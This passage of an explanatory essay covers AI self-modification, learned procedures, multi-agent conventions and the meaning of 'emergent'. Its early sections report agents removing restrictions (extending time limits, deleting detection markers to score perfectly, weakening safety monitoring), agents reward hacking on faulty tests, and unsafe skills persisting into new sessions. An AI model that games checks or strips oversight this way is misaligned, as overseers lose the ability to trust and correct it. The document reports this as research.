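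Changes to a workflow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues ran 20 rounds of an automatic search for a workflow that solved programming problems well. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them or chose the best. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted a malicious server over code that only printed messages simulating the contact.

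Their tests of tools are weaker evidence of drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then had a chance to reuse it where security mattered. For instance, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives that didn't check where the files would end up. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tests didn't compare the agents with an earlier, safer version of themselves, so the result may mostly show that the models wrote insecure code.

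#### Following an unsafe skill into a new session

Mao and colleagues designed a test that isolates the effect of saved skills. Each of its 25 sequences contains 21 tasks. Groups of three malicious tasks alternate with groups of three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each group. After 18 tasks, the researchers delete everything except the skill library and start a new session with three harmless tasks.

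The study tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills, all using the same model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The worst combination caused harm in 30.7% of the final tasks. When the agents couldn't update their skills, the rate stayed near zero, so a safety test with an empty skill library would have missed the problem.

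An attacker wrote the malicious tasks in this scenario. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The experiment shows that an agent can preserve an attack after the attacker has gone, but it provides little evidence that agents commonly acquire such habits through harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues' experiment with coding strategies is better evidence for that.

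A few malicious tasks can be enough to raise the rate of harm in a new session. In a separate test of two combinations, that rate was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. These two combinations were far more prone to harm than the average.

#### Do warnings and checks help?

Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to make an independent decision. With this instruction, the coding agent refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4%, and unsafe responses in the 40 written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still much worse than without the memories.

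Mao and colleagues added a program that inspects each new skill, deletes unsafe steps, and later retires skills that contribute to harm. On one agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks in that session, 40.7% instead of 53.3%, because some deleted steps had been useful. A gentler version, which tested its repairs on harmless tasks before accepting them, had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion, which seems the better compromise.

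### Removing limits that other people set

An agent that rewrites its own code may be improving one of its tools, such as its file editor, or loosening a restriction that someone else imposed on it, for example by extending its time limit or disabling a check. The two kinds of edit can look alike in code, particularly if the restriction is in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

An early example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research that Sakana AI presented in August 2024. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

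A case from the Darwin Gödel Machine is better documented. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop making up tool calls. Given a very long context, the underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was probably imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for showing no sign of made-up calls and another for using its tools.

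One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This left the check with nothing to detect, but the problem was still unsolved.

It's unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it, because agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", a normal change for a programmer to make. The agent did break an explicit instruction, but the high score could have come from a careless tidy-up. Either way, the system would have kept the edited version in its archive and favoured it as a parent, because selection depended only on the score.

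In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested this might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that can edit its own code can remove restrictions stored there, whatever its motive. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the markers were stored in the agent's code, but the sandbox enforced the time limit from outside, so an agent couldn't extend it by rewriting itself. The researchers suggest giving self-improving systems a similar safeguard, a part that the systems cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

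## Do AI systems make rules that nobody gave them?

AI systems do make rules that nobody gave them. Training can leave a network with a procedure that no programmer wrote, and groups of agents can settle on habits that nobody chose for them. But making a rule is different from changing one. A network that learned to add numbers during training may keep adding them the same way for as long as it is used. And an agent that edits its own instructions may only be saving a rule that a user dictated, as with the Git hook.

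### How a small network learned to add

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The count returns to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers and tested it on the rest. At first the network only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also got nearly all the other sums right. Nobody had given it a method, so the researchers studied its weights and internal values to find out how it worked out the answers.

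The network was using trigonometry. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works for 9 + 5, which should give 2:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle and represents the point by the cosine and sine of its angle. On the clock, 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).
2. It finds the point for the sum of the two angles, A and B, with two identities from school mathematics: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. This is the point at 60°, where the clock has its 2.
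3. It scores each possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next turns the point by about 45° on one circle, and by 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

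Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies (one for each circle) made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them slightly. This is strong evidence that the network relied on this method.

However, the task doesn't fully determine the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how later researchers found that different training settings can lead to different circuits for modular addition. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures also arrived at trigonometric identities.

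People still had a lot of influence on the result. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the network and a training method that penalises large weights. Without that penalty or something similar, their networks only memorised the training examples.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also learn procedures of this kind, but theirs are much harder to trace. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

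When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text in its training data, separately from learning to add. A model's account of the rule it follows is therefore weak evidence about the rule.

The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also works outside arithmetic problems. It became active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model was using the component to work out the date.

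Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models learn their own strategies during training, and that developers don't understand most of these strategies. The weights that store them don't change while the model is in use, so Claude adds a user's numbers with a method it learned in training rather than inventing a new one.

### A learning rule found by machine

The small transformer discovered a way to add, but people had designed the update rule that trained it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, had a computer search for the update rule itself. Their system, DiscoRL, looks for rules for reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards. A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the formula that a researcher would normally write. The search has two loops:

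- In the inner loop, an agent plays a game. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent's action probabilities and predictions should have been. The agent's weights then move towards these targets.
- In the outer loop, the system measures how well the updated agents play. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance, and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that helps.

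A toy version with one number, m, in place of the meta-network shows how the outer loop works. Suppose an agent has a single weight w and its performance is −(w − 3)², which is best at w = 3. The agent improves by adding m to w, and the outer loop improves this update rule by adjusting m. If w starts at 0 and m is 1, the agent reaches w = 1 and its performance is −4. The slope of performance with respect to m is −2(1 − 3) = 4, so raising m would help. With a step size of 0.1, m becomes 1.4. A new agent that starts at 0 then reaches 1.4, and its performance is −2.56.

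DiscoRL starts with a random meta-network, so its first update rule is useless. The released version, Disco103, came from training on 103 games that people had designed. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the search took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, including games that the search hadn't used. The rules improved as the researchers added more games to the search. The agents also had some extra outputs to which nobody had assigned a meaning. Through the search, these outputs came to carry information about coming events, such as large rewards.

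A machine-made rule doesn't always beat a human-made one, though. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known method that people had designed by 2015, on six tasks. DQN did better on four, including *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and Disco103 did better on the other two. But Gaspard's agents were small and had only 4 million steps to learn, while Oh and colleagues had trained image-based agents for up to 200 million, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well Disco103 can do at full scale.

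People chose the games, the measure of success, the design of the meta-network and the procedure that trained it. Gaspard tried to automate one of these choices by replacing the human-designed games with 16 games defined by randomly generated neural networks. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, though it usually lost to DQN. Gaspard still designed the family of random games and the test for choosing among them.

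The rule such a search produces normally stays fixed when people use it to train new agents. Luo and Li (2026) point out in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that the agents themselves keep changing. This is the situation Turing described, except that a machine found the unchanging rule.

### Names that a group settles on

Agents that learn together can develop habits that fail with other partners. Luo and Li trained pairs of agents to cook together in the video game *Overcooked*. Agents trained with a standard human-designed method scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Training had stored these habits in the agents' weights, but agents with fixed weights can also form conventions.

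In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions. It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

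The groups had 24 agents in the main experiments and up to 200 in others. They started with no shared name, but all the agents in a group eventually used the same one. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. The models' weights never changed, so the convention existed only in the agents' records of earlier rounds.

#### A bias that single agents don't have

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. On its first move, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

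By the third move, the model no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against a partner that played Q, then Q against a partner that played M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time, instead of the 85% expected if the model treated them alike. Across the most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time. Each extra M makes later matches on M more likely, so a small preference can decide what the whole group does. Testing single agents with empty memories would not have revealed this preference.

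#### How a few agents can change a convention

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

Group size also matters, but its effect depends on the model and doesn't follow a simple trend, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). In tests with 20 to 500 agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

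#### What the experimenters had already decided

In the naming game, the experimenters supplied the list of names and rewarded matches, which limits the finding a good deal. The agents didn't invent the idea of a shared name, and they couldn't choose a name outside the list. But the groups did decide which letter became the shared name, and their interactions produced a bias towards certain letters that nobody had planned.

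Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise another objection. The naming game is a classic experiment, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it, which the models then reproduced. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by memory of the game. That seems right for the bias but is less convincing for the groups' agreement, since a model that had learned the game in training would also have learned that repeating a successful name works.

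### Cheating that spreads between agents

A habit can also spread when the instructions forbid it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code always failed. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. Its instructions prohibited this kind of cheating.

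When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When their instructions included this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

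When the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the record. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Agents therefore seem to treat acceptance as permission, but an example of code that passes is often enough to lead them to cheat even without it.

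The habit depended heavily on the context. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents still in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights and the written prohibition stayed the same throughout.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

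Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. As in the naming game, the experimenter arranged much of the situation. Honest code could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are good evidence that cheating can spread this way, but they don't show how often it starts in ordinary work.

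### Did Facebook's bots invent a secret language?

According to a popular story from 2017, Facebook shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the research behind the story, which was about teaching chatbots to bargain. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, whose values could differ between the agents. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then they had one copy practise against another, using reinforcement learning to reward the first for the value of the items it obtained.

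Updating the weights of both agents "led to divergence from human language". The reward depended on the deal, so it did not favour normal English. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they kept one agent fixed as the model that imitated people and updated only the other. They also gave the learning agent one round of training on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

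The language drift came from weight updates that Lewis and colleagues were running, and they stopped it by changing which weights they updated. This was a routine correction to a training run. They then tested the resulting agents in negotiations with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

The agents learned a bargaining tactic that nobody had programmed. They sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, so they could give it up later as a concession.

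## What does "emergent" mean?

Researchers often describe conventions and tactics like these as emergent because nobody programmed them. But the word has several other meanings, and most of them can apply to a system that learns nothing and never changes its rules. The standard example of such a system is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970.

### New patterns from fixed rules

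The game takes place on a square grid. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At every step, all the cells update at once:

- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells, shown here as #:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
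. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the top cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell at the left end of the second row has three, so it becomes live. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

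Cells only switch on and off, so no cell has moved. The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement, and they are the same at every step. In Turing's terms, the rules of the game are the fixed F and the board is the state s. A new pattern can therefore appear while the rules stay the same, so calling a behaviour emergent doesn't imply that the system has modified itself.

The glider also makes prediction easier. On an otherwise empty board, it moves 100 cells along its diagonal in 400 steps, and we can predict this without updating any cells. We only need to track the glider's position and current phase, not the state of every cell on the board. This is called coarse-graining: replacing many small details with a few summary variables that still predict the system. If the glider runs into something, the shortcut fails and we have to update the individual cells again.

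### From Lewes to strong emergence

Philosophers have used "emergent" in many ways, but the common idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, is that emergent things arise out of more fundamental ones and yet are new or irreducible with respect to them. Most of the disagreement is about what "new" and "irreducible" mean.

In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), the English writer George Henry Lewes distinguished two kinds of effect. A resultant is a sum or difference of its causes, as when two forces pull a body in the same direction. An emergent is an effect in which we can't trace what each cause contributed. Water is unlike either oxygen or hydrogen, and in Lewes's day nobody could follow how the two gases become water. He hoped that a formula would one day describe the process, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". Lewes therefore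 called water an emergent partly because the process wasn't yet understood, and the term could stop applying once it was.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of science from them. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

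Anderson's main examples concern symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it spends equal time in each orientation, and the laws of physics are the same for both. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly or not at all. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed, although the laws are the same for both forms. Anderson writes that the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken". Like the glider, his large systems behave in new ways under the same laws.

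The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state and any outside influences or random events.

His best example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, which grows irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, and it stops growing after 1,103 steps. By contrast, a lone glider's position after 400 steps isn't weakly emergent, because the shortcut predicts it without running every step. Bedau concedes that researchers usually have no proof that a shortcut doesn't exist, so most claims of weak emergence rest on experience.

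Anyone who knows a weakly emergent system's rules and all the external conditions can, in principle, predict what it will do by simulating it. Statistical predictions are also possible. People generally can't tell by looking at a particular random board whether it will soon produce a glider, but they can run many boards and measure how often that happens.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the parts. If such phenomena exist, physics needs additional fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks that there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no apparent use to science. (Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for anything unexpected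 given the rules for the parts, and counts gliders as an example.)

#### Which of these senses apply to AI?

Strong emergence has little to do with claims about what AI systems can do. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology states that definitions of this kind "certainly do not apply to deep learning". Chalmers includes neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties can be deduced from low-level ones, though perhaps only with great difficulty. Anyone with a model's weights, code, input and random draws can calculate its output. If an AI system were conscious, its consciousness would be strongly emergent by Chalmers's argument, but that alone wouldn't make its outputs harder to deduce.

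Weak emergence is more plausible. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík compares large language models (LLMs) to cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life. He suggests that training a network is the only way to find out which abilities it will acquire.

Whether this is true depends on what one wants to derive. For example, once the small network has learned to add on a 113-hour clock, anyone can predict its answer to 100 + 50 by doing the sum instead of running it. But Nanda and colleagues did not know that it adds with cosines and sines until they had trained it and studied the result.

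### Five ways people use the word about AI

CSET applies the word "emergent" to every ability that a neural network acquires. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) concludes that very few features of language models have much to do with any technical sense of the word. These positions are compatible because they use different definitions. People use the word in at least five ways when discussing AI, and each needs its own test.

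Often "emergent" means that nobody explicitly programmed the ability or trained the system for it. Testing this requires examining the code, the training objective and the data. An ability can easily meet the programming condition, because developers specify how a network learns and don't enter facts such as "apples grow on trees". Whether the system was trained for the ability is much harder to check, since the data may contain thousands of examples of a task that nobody deliberately included. Havlík cites two contrasting definitions from earlier research: a property that a model has without explicit training for it, and a property that it learned from its training data. Neither definition implies surprise, since a developer who trains a model on French and English text may well expect it to translate.

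In research on language models, "emergent" most often describes an ability that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed this definition in 2022. Researchers test for this by giving models of several sizes the same task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

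That short definition doesn't mention surprise. CSET compares it to saying that professional basketball players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five. Wei and colleagues added that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This makes surprise part of the meaning, but only relative to a method of forecasting, so a better method could remove the label. (Whether the jumps are real is a separate dispute.)

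Behaviour can also emerge from interaction among agents. The test compares agents working alone with agents in a group, using the same weights and instructions. The bias towards certain letters in the naming game counts as emergent by this test, because agents with empty memories didn't show it. The instructions have to match because a difference in wording can look like a group effect, as it did at first in Vaid's experiments on cheating. A real group effect may surprise someone who has tested agents only one at a time, though they might have predicted it by measuring how a single agent responds to different histories and simulating the group from those measurements.

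"Emergent" can also describe unintended generalisation from narrow training. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. To show this, researchers compare the model's behaviour on those tasks before and after the fine-tuning. They also need to test a copy fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, in case any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. The bad behaviour is emergent in the sense that the developer didn't intend it, though a developer who knows the risk may expect it. Chalmers offers a similar definition, in which a designed system has interesting properties that weren't among the designer's goals.

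Krakauer and colleagues use "emergent" only for a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of the system. Berti and colleagues turn this into three questions. Does a simple internal mechanism track the ability? Does changing the mechanism change the behaviour? Does the mechanism "screen off" the weights, meaning that someone who knows its state learns nothing more about the behaviour from the individual weights?

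Nanda and colleagues' tests of its five circles showed that the network that learned to add does well on all three. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent have had no such test. This sense of "emergent" is unrelated to surprise. Nobody is surprised that engineers can use pressure and flow to predict how water will behave without tracking its molecules, since they have long done so.

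Surprise alone would be a poor test of emergence. Ronald and Sipper (2001) make it one of three conditions, but they note that people are easily surprised. They focus instead on how hard it is for an observer to reconcile a system's behaviour with its design. That difficulty depends on the observer, so Chalmers calls emergence, in its everyday scientific use, "a psychological property".

### Is in-context learning emergent?

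In-context learning gets a different answer from one test to the next.

| Sense of "emergent" | Does in-context learning qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not deducible from the parts even in principle | No. The weights, the code, the input and the random draws determine the output. |
| Derivable only by simulation | Not in simple cases. If B followed A earlier, one can predict that a model with induction heads will favour B after the next A. For harder tasks, nobody has proved it either way. |
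| Not explicitly programmed or trained for | It depends on the model. GPT-3's training only rewarded predicting the next token, though using patterns in the context helps with that. Von Oswald and colleagues deliberately trained small models to solve new regression problems from examples. |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Not in its basic form, since induction heads also form in small models. Learning from switched labels does seem to need a larger one. |
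| Arising from interaction among agents | No. A single model can do it. |
| Unintended generalisation from narrow training | Not in a typical language model, because its training text covers an enormous range of subjects. |
| A new internal organisation that permits a simpler description | In small models, yes, at least for repeated patterns. Switching off the induction heads sharply reduces the ability. In large models, the evidence is weaker. |

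Some people use "emergent abilities" as another name for in-context learning, according to Berti and colleagues. Others use in-context learning to argue that a model's abilities are not emergent. In a study that Berti and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities came from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Berti and colleagues caution that models have improved greatly since then.

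Havlík objects that a prompt is an integral part of how a network operates. At the level of single neurons, a worked example is a pattern of activity like any other input, so he thinks it makes no sense to credit an ability to the examples instead of the model. He is right that using the examples is something the model does. But Lu and colleagues still found out which abilities depended on the prompt by varying it. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an ability that needs examples should be called "emergent".

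### Do language models meet the scientific standard?

Krakauer and colleagues, who work at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, don't accept a sudden rise in a test score as evidence of emergence. They list five conditions and say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
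2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly as some variable passes a threshold, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small "alphabet" of components from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
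5. **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

They also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out systems, many simple, similar parts produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from a complex environment.

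This distinction raises the standard of proof for language models. Training adjusts every weight separately to fit an enormous amount of human text, so a model that performs well may simply have absorbed the structure of its data in great detail. A score alone can't show whether the network has found a simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues add that a program may fail until someone writes its last control loop and then work perfectly, which nobody would call emergence.

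They also doubt that a model's growth is comparable to water freezing. Temperature is a single number, but the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent weights, a vast body of text, or both.

Krakauer and colleagues think the most promising evidence comes from looking inside networks. Researchers trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like compression, but another group described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that it caused the model's correct moves. They conclude that the case for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

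The network that learned to add is a stronger case than Othello, at least for compression and novel bases, because its five circles are a small alphabet and the researchers tested their causal role. This doesn't show that the network can use the circles for any other task. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, yet they write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. The adding network's circles came from training and still permit a simple description, so it seems better to treat a structure's origin separately from whether it simplifies prediction.

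#### Havlík's reply

Havlík defends the opposite conclusion, that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent, without relying on scale. If people had only ever built very large models, nobody could identify any ability as emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, because there would be no smaller models to compare them with, yet the abilities would be the same. Networks can also acquire an ability suddenly during training while their size stays constant, as the adding network did when it stopped merely memorising its examples.

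Havlík attributes emergence to nonlinear interactions among many simple neurons, which let the whole do things that no single neuron can. He cites a finding that changing one weight by about one part in ten billion before training can alter the result as much as choosing new starting weights. He compares this with the weather, where tiny differences can also grow large.

This is good evidence that the details of a trained network are hard to foresee, but it doesn't show that the network's abilities are. Havlík himself cites research in which the average error of language models falls along a smooth curve as they get larger. He also goes too far when he writes that the behaviour of a whole model can't be derived analytically from that of its individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues roughly did so for one small network, though nobody has done it for an entire large language model.

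The two sides agree that a definition of emergence has to refer to what happens inside the network rather than to a benchmark curve. They disagree about what else it needs. For Havlík, it's enough that the abilities of the whole don't follow in any simple way from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues also want someone to find the simpler description. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain combines the two ideas by revising Bedau's account to require that the large-scale states be derivable only by simulation and that they be compressible.

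If Krakauer and colleagues' definition is right, emergence helps with control. They write that the simpler descriptions it makes possible provide "levers for control and design". An engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because the steel's strength and stiffness sum up what the atoms do. A model that had absorbed its data without forming any simpler internal structure would fail their test for emergence and would probably be harder to control than one that passed.

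### How the confusion reached Congress

Public debate has both exaggerated emergence and dismissed it too quickly. CSET gives an example of each.

A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET points out that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included models teaching themselves. The unexpected skills came from training that developers ran, but the voiceover described them as if the systems had modified themselves.

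The science committee of the US House of Representatives made the opposite mistake. After Stanford researchers argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of metric, the committee wrote that the original paper by Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET considers this an overstatement, partly because Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual improvement look sudden. The Stanford argument also concerned only abilities that appear with scale, so it has no bearing on conventions among agents or the side effects of narrow training.

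CSET explains that policymakers care about emergence mainly because dangerous abilities might appear without warning. If a somewhat larger model could suddenly find and exploit serious software flaws, people would have less time to prepare than if the ability had grown predictably. The ability would be just as dangerous whether or not anyone called it emergent.

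## Do new abilities appear suddenly, and can they be forecast?

Some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, but several of the best-known jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Developers can now forecast a larger model's test scores fairly well if smaller models already do better than guessing. Forecasting when an ability will first appear is much harder.

### The jumps that started the debate

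The standard example is three-digit addition. As GPT-3 models got larger, their accuracy rose from about 1% to 8% and then 80%, a jump that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues highlighted in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Google DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

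*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. One of them shows how extrapolating from smaller models can go wrong. The largest GPT-3, given one worked example, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general design with 540 billion weights, and it did better than guessing.

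Meanwhile, the training loss of language models was falling smoothly. The loss is the average of −log(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Addition makes up a tiny part of what a model predicts, so the model's ability to add can change abruptly while the average loss hardly moves.

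The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, later beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation.

### How scoring can create a jump

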